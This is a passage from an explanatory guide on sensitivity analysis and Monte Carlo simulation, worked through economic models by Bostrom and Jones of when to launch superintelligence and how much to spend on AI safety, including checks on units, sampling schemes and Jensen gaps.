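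### Bostrom's 97% cutoff

The first model in Bostrom's 2026 paper is simpler still. It assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, their death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and they live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when the risk is below about 97%.

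This is Jones's formula with years of life in place of welfare. If a good outcome adds only 20 years, the cutoff drops to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If all 60 years are also twice as pleasant, the cutoff is 1 − 40/120, or 67%.

Forum readers criticised the 1,400-year figure as arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary, and said that the model shows only when a launch increases life expectancy, not whether a 97% risk is acceptable. The exact figure has little effect on the cutoff, which is already 80% if people live for another 200 years and cannot rise more than 3 percentage points above 97% however long they live.

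The cutoff depends much more on the discount rate, which is zero in this model. Most of the 1,400 years are far in the future, so even a modest rate removes most of their weight. The discounting formula in the appendix to Bostrom's paper implies a cutoff of 61% at 1.5% a year and 44% at 3%. The paper's later models use 3% as their medium rate, which would cut the figure that most readers remember by more than half.

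Bostrom's and Jones's models would nearly agree if given the same inputs. Bostrom's cutoff is 97% and Jones's is 27% to 29% for halved mortality, mainly because Jones assumes a smaller fall in the death rate and applies discounting. With no discounting and no change in the quality of life, Bostrom's cutoff equals the percentage by which the death rate falls, which he assumes is 97%. Jones assumes a fall of 50%, and discounting lowers his cutoff from 50% to 25%. Higher consumption from economic growth then raises it to between 27% and 29%.

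### Why the longest delays lie between the extremes

In his next model, Bostrom allows the launch to be delayed. He assumes that safety research lowers the risk of the launch killing everyone by a fixed percentage each year, and he calculates how long to wait. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die of other causes in the meantime.

Let m₀ be the annual death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400, or 0.07%), p₀ the risk if the launch happens today, and s the rate at which safety work lowers it, written as a continuous rate. Expected years of life are highest at a delay of:

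t = (1/s) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

A negative answer means launching immediately. The formula is equivalent to launching once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s). That level is 18.6% if safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year, and 69% if it lowers the risk by 1% a year, because waiting longer would then reduce the risk so little.

The paper tabulates the best delay for seven rates of progress and seven initial risks. Three of its columns are enough to show the pattern:

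| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 0.1% | launch now | launch now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years (should be 31.4) |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

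The optimal delay before launch is longest when safety work proceeds at a moderate pace. If the work is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime, and if it is very fast, the risk soon becomes small enough that there is no reason to wait longer. With an initial risk of 50%, the longest delay is 9.6 years, when safety work reduces the risk by about 7.6% a year.

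A tornado chart can miss a long delay recommended at intermediate rates of safety progress, because it shows only the results at the two ends of the range. Those ends might be 0.1% and 99% a year, which give an immediate launch and a delay of just under a year. The bar would be short, and the modeller would conclude that the rate of progress hardly matters, even though a rate between the two gives a delay of nearly a decade. Modellers can avoid this mistake by calculating the result at several points along each range and plotting it as a curve.

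Computer searches can fail in a similar way. The code for *‘The AI Dilemma’*, the forum extension of Jones's model, mistakenly looked for a local optimum rather than a global one. Such a search stops at the first point that is better than its neighbours, even if a much better one lies further away.

The 14.3 years in the last column is a mistake in Bostrom's paper. A reader who had rebuilt the model in code pointed it out in the paper's forum discussion, and the published formula gives 31.4 years. The error is small, since 14.3 is the correct value for the cell to its left, where the initial risk is 80%. But it makes the delays for a 95% risk look about the same at progress rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, when the delay at 1% is roughly double the other two.

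An unlimited lifespan after a successful launch raises m₀ − m₁ only from 2.43% to 2.5%, so with an initial risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, the best delay falls from 9.4 years to 9.1. This contradicts another reader's claim that if people could live for a million years after a successful launch, the model would recommend an immediate launch for all but extreme inputs. A longer life after the launch makes it more important to survive until then, but also more important that the launch doesn't fail.

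### Large changes in the answer can have small consequences

The reader who found the error also tested what happens if people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that safety progress cuts by 10% a year, the recommended delay before launch rose from 8 months to 11 years, while life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. By the same formula, the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to about 6%. Every delay in the table grew by at least four years.

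The best launch date is much less stable than the outcome because expected lifespan changes slowly around its peak. Postponing the launch by a decade would shorten the expected lifespan of people alive today only slightly. A tornado chart with the delay on its horizontal axis would make the choice of date look more consequential for them than it is. A second chart is worth drawing to show how much expected lifespan they would lose if the chosen date was best for the central inputs but one of those inputs was wrong.

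### What a test of one input at a time leaves out

In the race-or-pause example, the effect of r depends on the value of p, which is called an interaction. The chart gives r a swing of 2.5 years with p held at 3%. At the 95th percentile of p, the same change in r moves the net gain by 15 years, and at the 5th percentile by 0.4 years. A tornado chart doesn't show interactions because it varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

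Because the inputs interact, testing them one at a time also makes a recommendation look safer than it is. In the example, each switching value differs from the central value by a factor of 1.85. But if all four inputs are wrong in the direction that favours a pause, an error of 17% in each is enough to reach the switching point. The values are then 3.5% for p, 23% for r, 210 years for W and 1.7 years for k, and few people would claim to know any of these inputs that precisely.

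Changing one input can have opposite effects depending on the value of another. Jones gives more weight to the future in the case where AI makes consumption infinite and γ is 2. If AI does not affect the death rate, the cutoff falls from 7% to 3%, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%, because the longer lives of future people count for more. A modeller who varied only the discount rate would therefore conclude that concern for the future is a reason for caution if mortality were fixed at today's level, and the opposite if it were fixed at half that level.

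That result comes partly from assuming a constant birth rate, which makes the population grow faster forever when fewer people die. In a simpler case from Jones, a fixed number of people are born each year instead, the future isn't discounted, and lifespans double. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare would then accept a risk of up to 50%.

The delay model has similar interactions. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, the best policy is to launch immediately. A discount rate of 3% changes that to a wait of 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, immediate launch is best again. A modeller who changed the discount rate and the quality of life only separately would miss that their effects can cancel out.

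A later model by Bostrom drops the assumption that safety progress is constant. In it, researchers learn fastest in the first months after they have a system ready to deploy, so the best pause often comes at that stage and lasts months or a few years. He then tests a case where ordinary medicine cuts the death rate to 1/1,400 before the launch. The best pauses become longer, but not dramatically so at a discount rate of 3%, because discounting by itself lowers the value of a later launch. At 1.5%, the same change has a larger effect, especially where the initial risk is very high.

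Bostrom acknowledges that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify a much later launch, perhaps in 50 years, but he does not estimate how likely they are to arrive without superintelligence. One forum reader objected that this probability belonged in the main calculation. Changing one input can show that the change would matter, but the modeller still has to decide how much weight to give it.

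These problems grow with the number of inputs. Saltelli and Annoni (2010) explain why with geometry in *How to avoid a perfunctory sensitivity analysis*. If each input is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, two inputs form a square, three form a cube, and ten form a ten-dimensional cube. Changing one input at a time only produces points on the lines that run through the centre, parallel to the sides. All these points are inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. With two inputs, the ball is a circle that fills 79% of the square. With the four inputs of the race-or-pause example, the ball fills 31% of the space, and with ten it fills 0.25%.

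Changing one input at a time is less of a problem for some models than for others. If a model adds its inputs together, the effect of changing all of them is the sum of the separate effects, so no combination needs its own test. The race-or-pause formula is nearly as simple, because its benefit is a product of three inputs and anyone can work out the combinations of extreme values by hand. Bostrom's delay formula and Jones's welfare ratio are harder to extrapolate, and the published models that use them have more inputs than the example does. Testing every combination is rarely practical, because ten inputs with only five values each would require almost 10 million runs.

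## Running a Monte Carlo simulation and checking it

A Monte Carlo simulation varies all the inputs at once but doesn't try every combination. It samples combinations at random, and values that a distribution treats as likely come up more often. For the race-or-pause example, the procedure is:

1. Pick a random number between 0 and 1 for each of the four inputs.
2. Treat each number as a percentile and look up the value at that percentile of the input's distribution.
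3. Cap p and r at 1, calculate p × r × W − k, and store the result.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.
5. Calculate the mean of the stored results, their percentiles and the share above zero.

Suppose the first four random numbers are 0.80, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.50. The 80th percentile of p is 7.6%, the 35th percentile of r is 15.9%, the 60th percentile of W is 194 years and the median of k is 2 years. The net gain is 0.076 × 0.159 × 194 − 2, or about +0.3, so pausing is better in this draw.

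With enough draws, the mean net gain settles at about +0.19 years of consumption, and pausing is better in about 33% of draws. The central values give a net gain of −0.92, but the mean is positive because a few draws with a high p have very large gains.

The example is simple enough to check without a simulation. Products and ratios of lognormal inputs are also lognormal, so the logarithm of p × r × W / k has a normal distribution, with a mean of −0.62 and a standard deviation of 1.38. It has a 32.8% chance of being above zero. If a program gives 30% after a million draws, it has a bug. Most published models have no exact answer to compare with, but a modeller can often simplify one until it has an exact answer and test the code on that version.

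### How many draws are enough

Two runs of the same simulation give slightly different answers because they use different random numbers. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a mean, it is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. In the example, the standard deviation is 4.9 years.

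| Draws | Standard error of the mean net gain | Standard error of the share favouring a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.16 years | 1.5 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 0.05 years | 0.5 points |
| 100,000 | 0.02 years | 0.15 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 years | 0.05 points |

With 1,000 draws, the error is almost as large as the mean of +0.19, and about one run in nine would give a negative mean, which would reverse the recommendation. Estimating the mean takes many draws because it depends heavily on rare ones. The 1% of draws with the largest benefits, only ten in a run of 1,000, account for about a seventh of the total benefit.

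### Random, Latin hypercube and Sobol sampling

Purely random draws leave gaps and clusters, and two other schemes spread them more evenly. One of them, Latin hypercube sampling, divides each input's distribution into as many equally likely intervals as there are draws, takes one value from each interval, and pairs the values of the different inputs at random. With four draws, one value of p would be below 1.4%, one between 1.4% and 3%, one between 3% and 6.3%, and one above 6.3%. In the race-or-pause example, this method cuts the standard error of the mean by almost half. Purely random sampling would need about three and a half times as many draws to do the same. The modeller has to choose the number of draws in advance because the intervals depend on it.

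A Sobol sequence is deterministic and places each new point in a gap between earlier ones. For a single input, the sequence starts 0.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0.375, 0.875, which gives values for p of 3%, 6.3%, 1.4%, 2.1% and 10.6%. In a smooth model with few inputs, ten times as many points can cut the error by a factor of nearly ten, compared with about three for random draws. The advantage is smaller if the result jumps at some point or the model has many inputs. The usual formula for the standard error doesn't apply to a Sobol sequence, so modellers estimate the error by randomly scrambling the sequence several times and comparing the answers.

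Both schemes save computing time, which matters for a model that takes minutes per run but hardly at all for a formula with four inputs. They do not make the input distributions more accurate.

### Using the same draws for every policy

A modeller who compares policies should calculate the value of each one from the same draws. In the example, a race is worth (1 − p) × W and a pause is worth (1 − p + p × r) × W − k. If both calculations use the same draw, the (1 − p) × W term cancels and the difference is p × r × W − k, the net gain from pausing.

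If the modeller draws parameters separately for each policy, W might be 250 years for the race and 150 for the pause, and the difference between the policies' results would mostly reflect that chance difference in W. The standard deviation of the difference rises from 4.9 years to about 80, so the modeller needs about 270 times as many draws for the same precision. The share of draws in which pausing is better is also wrong, at about 50% instead of 33%, and adding draws doesn't correct it.

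When a modeller changes a distribution to see how it affects the results, it helps to run both versions with the same seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws. The new distribution is then the only difference between the two runs. Most software lets the user fix the seed.

### Jones's model of safety spending

Jones used a much larger simulation in his 2025 paper, which asks how much of its income a society should spend on making AI safer. The model has one period of T years, with a single risk of extinction at the end. During the period, people divide their income, which Jones sets to 1, between consumption and a share x for safety. They choose x to maximise:

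u(1 − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u is the utility of consumption during the period, δ(x) is the risk of extinction after spending x, V is the value of the life that survivors go on to have, and β discounts it to the present. The risk falls as spending rises:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk without any spending, and φ is the share of it that money can remove. The effectiveness of spending, α, is hard to picture, so Jones derives it from a more intuitive number, ξ. This is the share of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent an entire year's gross domestic product (GDP) on safety. The conversion is α = −T × ln(1 − ξ).

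At the best level of spending, the last dollar is worth as much in safety as in consumption. This is the first-order condition:

u′(1 − x) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the utility lost by consuming slightly less, and the right side is the fall in risk multiplied by what survival is worth. With γ = 2, the condition becomes:

e^(αx) = α × φ × δ₀ × v × (1 − x)²

where v is the discounted value of a life when the risk arrives, or about 122 at the central values. When x is zero, the left side is 1. Spending is therefore worthwhile only if α × φ × δ₀ × v is greater than 1. At Jones's central values it is 4.2, although he uses an approximation that gives 3.

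Jones gives each uncertain input a uniform distribution:

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| δ₀, risk of extinction without safety spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| φ, share of the risk that spending can remove | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| ξ, share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of a person's remaining life today | 180 years of consumption | 90 to 270 |
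| T, years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

At the central values, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP in every year of the period, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one input at a time. Doubling the initial risk raises the best level to 23.2%, and lowering φ to 0.2 cuts it to 5.9%. The best level is highest when effectiveness, ξ, is in the middle of its range. It falls to 7.2% when ξ is 0.2, because the measures are too weak to justify spending more, and to 12.5% when ξ is 0.8, because strong measures need less money.

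None of these tests gives a result below 5% of GDP, but the simulation often gives zero. Jones reports 10 million draws for each of three cases:

| | Mean of the best spending levels | Draws with no spending | Draws with at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today, risk 0 to 2% | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Some altruism, risk 0 to 2% | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Only people alive today, risk 0 to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

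The zeros come from draws that combine a low risk with ineffective spending, and changing one input at a time never produces that combination. The best level of spending also rises steeply once any spending is worthwhile. In the first case, it falls between zero and 1% of GDP in only 1.8% of draws.

In the altruistic case, people also care about a future population as large as today's, and Jones values each future life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. At the central values, this raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5%.

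The mean of 8.1% averages the amounts that would be best to spend if people knew the inputs in each draw. This is different from the best single amount to spend without knowing them.

Ten million draws are far more than this model needs. The standard error of the 33.1% estimate is about 0.015 percentage points, and with 10,000 draws it would be only about half a point. Raising the upper limit of the risk input from 2% to 10% increases the mean from 8.1% to 20.7%. The choice of that limit affects the results far more than the number of draws does, and the standard error doesn't include this uncertainty.

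### Checking the units

A simple check on any recommended policy is to compare its total cost with its total benefit in the same unit. The check below uses the figures in Jones's March 2025 draft, but it is not a published finding.

Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk of extinction by 0.33 percentage points. The model treats consumption and GDP as equal, so if a life is worth 122 years of consumption when the risk arrives, this reduction is worth 0.41 years of GDP. At the full 180 years, it is worth 0.6. The policy therefore costs roughly two and a half to four times what it is worth. Jones estimates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth only 60% of one year's GDP.

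The discrepancy appears to come from the units. Jones sets income to 1 for the whole period, so in a ten-year period one year's GDP is 0.1. The formula for α uses this convention, but he enters the value of a life as 180, which is measured in years of consumption. Measured in ten-year periods, it would be 18. The model therefore overvalues a life by a factor of ten relative to society's spending on safety.

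Solving the equation with these mixed units gives 15.8% for a ten-year period, 16.9% for five years and 10.2% for twenty, all of which match Jones's draft. It also gives zero spending in 33.1% of draws.

If life and income are both measured in ten-year periods, α × φ × δ₀ × v at the central values is 0.42 instead of 4.2. This is below 1, so the best level of spending is zero. It is also zero if society does all its spending in a single year, because α is then a tenth as large. With the other inputs at their central values, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%.

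| Risk without spending | Best spending, mixed units | Best spending, consistent units |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 3% | 27.4% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

When the units are consistent, the best level of spending is zero in all of Jones's one-at-a-time tests except the altruistic one, where it is about 5% of GDP instead of 29.5%. With his baseline distributions, the best level is zero in about 85% of draws, and its mean across all draws falls from 8.1% of GDP to roughly half a percent. With the wider range for the risk, it is zero in about half the draws.

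The case for large spending therefore depends on a higher risk than Jones assumes. His baseline range of 0 to 2% is below the 2.4% threshold. A 5% risk, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, would justify spending 8.3% of GDP even if future generations were given no weight.

The draft's introduction has a rougher calculation that does keep the units consistent. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to a person whose life is valued at $10 million, and Jones spreads this over two decades to get about 5% of GDP a year. This is an upper limit because it is the most that people would pay to remove the whole risk. If money can remove only part of it, the best level of spending has to be lower.

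Jones may have a reason for the units that is not in the draft. His main figures had not changed by January 2026, when an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026) reported average spending of slightly more than 8% of GDP and no spending in about a third of the simulations. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), still says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios.

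### What two economists questioned instead

Two economists who commented on the paper did not raise the problem with the units. Lashkari (2023) converts the baseline result into dollars in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a set of slides whose date must be a mistake because the paper is from 2025. The result is 16% of $86,000, or almost $14,000 per person a year, which adds up to about $138,000 over ten years. Using Jones's value of $7.5 million for a life at risk a decade from now, a cut in risk of 0.33 percentage points is worth $25,000. The gap between spending and benefit is wider in dollars than in years of consumption because GDP per person is about 1.5 times consumption per person.

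Lashkari asks whether the survey forecasts used to estimate the risk are biased, for example by the wording of the questions. He also asks whether safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development, since many proposals for reducing the risk would also slow development. A simulation of Jones's model cannot capture this slowdown, because no input represents it.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compares the value of a life with what governments pay to prevent a global disaster. She estimates that American spending on asteroid defence, a generous estimate of which is $3 billion, lowered the chance of a collision that would wipe out the US population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. For a population of 340 million, that implies a value of about $750,000 per life, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million.

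This is far below the bottom of Jones's range, so none of his 10 million draws includes a value close to it. At $750,000, even the version with mixed units gives zero spending at the central values. But low spending may not show what people think their lives are worth. Chevalier suggests that the public may find small probabilities hard to judge, and that countries may leave the cost to others because everyone benefits from asteroid defence. If so, her figure is evidence of what governments are likely to spend on AI safety rather than what they should spend.

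### Finding the best policy in each draw

Jones's program has to find the best level of spending in every draw. The search is easy because one side of his equation rises with spending and the other falls, so they cross at most once. In models with more than one choice, a search can stop at a local optimum.

This happened in the code for *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a forum post in which AI raises growth from 2% to 30% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction while it is running. The author first tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The effect on the value of the future ranges from a loss of around 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%. The pause is beneficial only when γ is low and either the discount rate is also low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%.

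The author then uses a computer to calculate the best length for both the pause and the period of running the AI afterwards. Each year of pausing lowers the yearly risk by 10% or 20%. In the original results, the best pause was 5 years in one case and 13 in another, which cut the yearly risk to 0.6% and 0.27%. In other cases the best pause was zero, but the correction of August 2025 showed that some of these zeros were wrong.

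A search for the best pause length can stop at zero if the first months of a pause do more harm than good, even when a pause of several years would be better than none. A modeller can start the search from several different points, or calculate welfare for a range of pause lengths and pick the length with the highest welfare. Entering a few policies by hand can also show that the search has failed, for example if a five-year pause gives higher welfare than the program's supposed optimum of zero.

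## How the expected outcome differs from the outcome at expected values

In the race-or-pause example, the simulation gives a mean net gain from pausing of about +0.19 years of consumption, but a single calculation using the median of each input gives −0.92. Using the means instead would have given a result within 0.02 years of the simulated one. In other models, even the means give the wrong answer because the equations are nonlinear.

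The error that remains when a modeller enters the correct means is the Jensen gap, after the mathematician Johan Jensen. It is the expected outcome minus the outcome at the expected inputs. Jensen's inequality gives its sign. For an uncertain input X and a function f:

- if f curves upwards (is convex), E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X])
- if f curves downwards (is concave), E[f(X)] ≤ f(E[X])
- if f is a straight line, the two are equal

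Suppose X is equally likely to be 1 or 3 and the outcome is X². The expected value of X is 2, and the outcome at that value is 4. But the possible outcomes are 1 and 9, so the expected outcome is 5, which is 1 higher.

A second-order approximation estimates the size of the gap from the mean μ and variance σ² of the input:

E[f(X)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ × f″(μ) × σ²

The second derivative, f″, measures the curvature. In the example, f″ is 2 and the variance is 1, so the formula gives 4 + 1 = 5, which is exact. For most functions the formula is only a rough approximation, and it becomes less accurate as the input's range widens.

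### When average inputs give the exact answer

The race-or-pause formula, p × r × W − k, is linear in each input when the others are held fixed. If the inputs are also independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means. Before p and r are capped, the expected net gain is therefore 5.49% × 23.9% × 188.3 − 2.27, or +0.21.

The simulation gives +0.19 rather than +0.21 because it caps p and r at 1. The cap bends a straight line downwards, which creates a Jensen gap of −0.02, the only one in the example. The much larger difference between +0.21 and −0.92 comes from using medians where the calculation needs means. This input error can be corrected without a simulation.

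Simulating such a model still shows how widely the results vary, but it gives the same expected value as a calculation using the inputs' means. If the inputs are correlated, the two values differ, because the mean of a product is then not the product of the means.

### An uncertain hazard rate

Many models describe danger as a hazard rate, the chance per year that a catastrophe happens. With a constant hazard h, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht), which is convex in h. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3.9% a year, with a mean of 2%. If the modeller discounts the future at 1% a year, the value of the future is 1/(0.01 + h), in years of life at today's quality.

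| | Hazard 0.1% | Hazard 3.9% | Average of the two | At the mean hazard, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving 50 years | 95% | 14% | 55% | 37% |
| Value of the future | 91 years | 20 years | 56 years | 33 years |
| Gain from halving the hazard | 4.3 years | 13.5 years | 8.9 years | 16.7 years |

Using the mean hazard understates the chance of survival by 18 percentage points and the value of the future by two fifths. The second-order approximation corrects most of the error in the chance of survival, with an estimate of 53%, but only about 60% of the error in the value of the future, with an estimate of 47 years.

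Uncertainty about the hazard can strengthen or weaken the case for a safety measure, depending on how the measure reduces risk. Removing a one-off extinction risk of 1 percentage point today saves 1% of the future's value, which is worth 0.56 years on average. A modeller who uses the mean hazard would calculate only 0.33 years and undervalue the measure. The same modeller would value a measure that halves the yearly hazard at almost twice its true expected worth, because most of the future's expected value lies in the world where the hazard is already only 0.1%, and halving it there achieves little.

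The expected hazard also falls over time, even though the hazard is constant in each of the two worlds. A world that has survived for 50 years has an 87% probability of being the safer one, and its expected hazard is 0.6% a year instead of 2%. Sozou (1998) used this effect in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* to study how people value delayed rewards. If a reward might be lost at a known, constant hazard rate, a risk-neutral person should discount it exponentially. In experiments, people instead discount as though the hazard fell with the length of the delay, which is how they should behave if they don't know the hazard.

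The exact result depends on the distribution of the hazard. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains that some distributions make the average survival curve a hyperbola, 1/(1 + kt). One of these is the exponential distribution with mean k. If the mean hazard is 2% a year, this distribution gives a 50% chance of surviving 50 years and a 9% chance of surviving 500, compared with about 1 in 22,000 for 500 years if the hazard is known to be 2%.

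All these results assume that the hazard is unknown but persistent. If a new coin toss each year decided whether that year's hazard was 0.1% or 3.9%, the chance of surviving 50 years would be 37%, the same as at the mean hazard. Sampling a new hazard for every year of a simulated future therefore removes most of the gap, while sampling one hazard for the whole future preserves it. Which method is right depends on whether the doubt is about luck from year to year or about how dangerous the technology is. For advanced AI, most of the doubt is about how dangerous the technology is.

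### An uncertain discount rate

A discount rate enters the equations the same way as a hazard rate, so it produces the same kind of gap. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) argues that when future interest rates are unknown, economists should average the discount factors, not the rates. A discount factor is what a dollar at a future date is worth today. The table shows the value today of a future $1,000 when the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% forever.

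| Paid in | At 1% | At 5% | Average | At the mean rate, 3% | Single rate that gives the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $905 | $607 | $756 | $741 | 2.8% |
| 100 years | $368 | $7 | $187 | $50 | 1.7% |
| 400 years | $18 | under 1 cent | $9 | under 1 cent | 1.2% |

Over ten years, averaging across the scenarios gives nearly the same value as using the mean rate. Over a century, the average is almost four times the value at the mean rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% scenario. The single rate that would give the same average starts near the mean and falls towards the lowest possible rate as the time horizon lengthens, as Weitzman proves for any set of scenarios with non-negative long-run rates.

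The effect again depends on rates being persistent. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) uses two centuries of American interest rates to measure this persistence, and finds that the data do not show whether rates wander freely or return to an average. Governments have used the idea despite this doubt. Freeman, Groom and Pizer note that Britain and France adopted declining discount rates, while the United States had kept a constant one.

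Weitzman assumes that the project is small compared with the world economy and that its payoff is unrelated to which scenario occurs. Neither assumption holds for a decision about advanced AI. If AI greatly speeds up growth, interest rates will probably be high and people will probably be rich, so the payoffs in high-rate scenarios go to people who need them less. Weitzman says that relaxing the assumptions complicates the mathematics but doesn't change the basic point.

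The method of averaging can greatly change the result in Bostrom's first model. The cutoff, the highest risk at which launching superintelligence increases life expectancy, is 97% without discounting and 44% at a rate of 3%. If the two rates are equally likely, the correct calculation averages the value of life across them before computing the cutoff. A successful launch is worth an expected 716 discounted years and no launch is worth 29, so the cutoff is 1 − 29/716, or 96%. This is close to the undiscounted cutoff because the undiscounted scenario contributes 700 of the 716 years. Using the mean rate of 1.5% instead gives a cutoff of 61%, and averaging the two cutoffs gives 71%.

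This averaging makes sense if the discount rate represents an unknown fact, such as the return on capital. It is harder to defend if we are unsure how much the future ought to count. It can also give the lowest rates unlimited influence. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* describes a climate model in which the expected loss approaches infinity because the rate might be close to zero.

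### Uncertain growth and relative risk aversion

The sign of the gap for economic growth depends on γ. Suppose AI makes consumption grow at either 2% or 18% a year for 40 years, with equal probability. Starting from 1, consumption reaches 2.2 in the first case and 1,339 in the second, for an average of 671. At the mean growth rate of 10%, it would reach only 55. For a modeller who cares about average consumption, using the mean growth rate would therefore understate the benefits of AI by a factor of 12.

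The result changes when the modeller converts consumption into utility. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), growth at rate g for T years adds g × T to utility, which is linear in g, so expected utility equals utility at the mean growth rate. When γ is 2, utility is ū − 1/c, where 1/c is the shortfall from the maximum possible utility, ū. This shortfall averages 0.225 across the two cases, compared with 0.018 at the mean growth rate, and nearly all of the 0.225 comes from the slow-growth case. The uncertain prospect is as good as certain growth of 3.7% a year, far below the mean of 10%. In general, using the mean growth rate understates expected utility when γ is below 1 and overstates it when γ is above 1.

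At γ = 2, uncertainty about growth lowers Jones's 2023 cutoff for the risk of extinction. The cutoff is 4.9% if growth under AI is known to be 10%. In his formula, welfare falls short of its level at infinite wealth by 1/(0.02 + g), where g is the growth rate, so the shortfall is 8.3 at 10% growth. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, the shortfall is 25 or 5, with a mean of 15. Expected welfare with AI is then 335 instead of 341.7. Welfare without AI is 325, so the cutoff falls to 1 − 325/335, or 3.0%. Someone who put the risk at 4% would adopt the technology if growth were known to be 10%, but reject it if 10% were only the average of 2% and 18%. With logarithmic utility, the cutoff is about 36% in both cases.

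The utility gap of 0.2 is only 3% of the maximum utility of 7, but it removes a large part of the gain from higher consumption, because that whole gain is small when γ is 2.

### The same uncertainty in a different part of the equation

Modellers can sometimes choose which input to treat as uncertain, and the choice can reverse the sign of the gap between the expected outcome and the outcome at expected values. Crost and Traeger (2010), in *Risk and Aversion in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, test this in a model closely related to DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy. Their model divides output by 1 + b × T^a, where T is the rise in temperature, b is the damage coefficient and a is the damage exponent, with a central value of 2.

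At 3°C of warming, the damage term b × T^a is 2.56% at the central values. Crost and Traeger set the uncertainty about the exponent so that its effect at 3°C would be similar to that of uncertainty about the coefficient. Moving the coefficient one standard deviation down or up gives damage of 1.39% or 3.73%, which average 2.56%, the same as the central value. Doing the same with the exponent gives 1.74% or 3.75%, which average 2.75%. Because the damage term is in a denominator, uncertainty about the coefficient makes the expected loss of output slightly smaller than the loss at the coefficient's mean.

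Uncertainty about the coefficient lowers the best carbon tax a little, while uncertainty about the exponent raises it considerably. Attitudes to risk explain almost none of these changes. In simulations with an uncertain climate response, the best policy was nearly the same whether relative risk aversion was 0, 2 or 9.5, and changed noticeably only at an extreme value of 50. The effect of uncertainty there came mainly from the curvature of the equations.

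The same problem can arise in a model of AI risk where an annual hazard lasts for an uncertain time. The modeller could sample the hazard, the duration or the total risk. Treating all values in a range as equally likely can give a different expected loss for each choice, and there may be no evidence about which choice is right.

### Averaging the best policies

So far the policy has been fixed and only its outcome has been uncertain. When a model also chooses the policy, there are three ways to arrive at a recommendation:

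1. Find the best policy for the mean inputs.
2. Find the best policy in each draw and average those policies.
3. Find the single policy with the highest average welfare across all the draws.

The third is the right method for a decision-maker who has to act before learning the inputs and who wants the highest expected welfare.

Jones's simpler 2023 model illustrates the difference. With logarithmic utility, society should run the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, and not at all if it is 2%. If the two risks are equally likely, the mean risk is 1.5%, and the best running time at that mean is 6.7 years. The average of the two best running times is 20 years. The best single running time, T, is 7.5 years, which maximises the average of e^(−δT) × (6 + 0.1T) over the two values of the risk δ.

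| Years of running the AI | Expected utility | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 6.7 (best at the mean risk) | 6.036 | 9% |
| 7.5 (best single policy) | 6.036 | 11% |
| 20 (average of the best policies) | 5.96 | 26% |
| 40 | 5.60 | 44% |

Each of the two best policies is ideal in a different world. Their average suits neither world and is worse than never using the AI. The policy for the mean risk does almost as well as the best policy overall in this model, but it might not in others.

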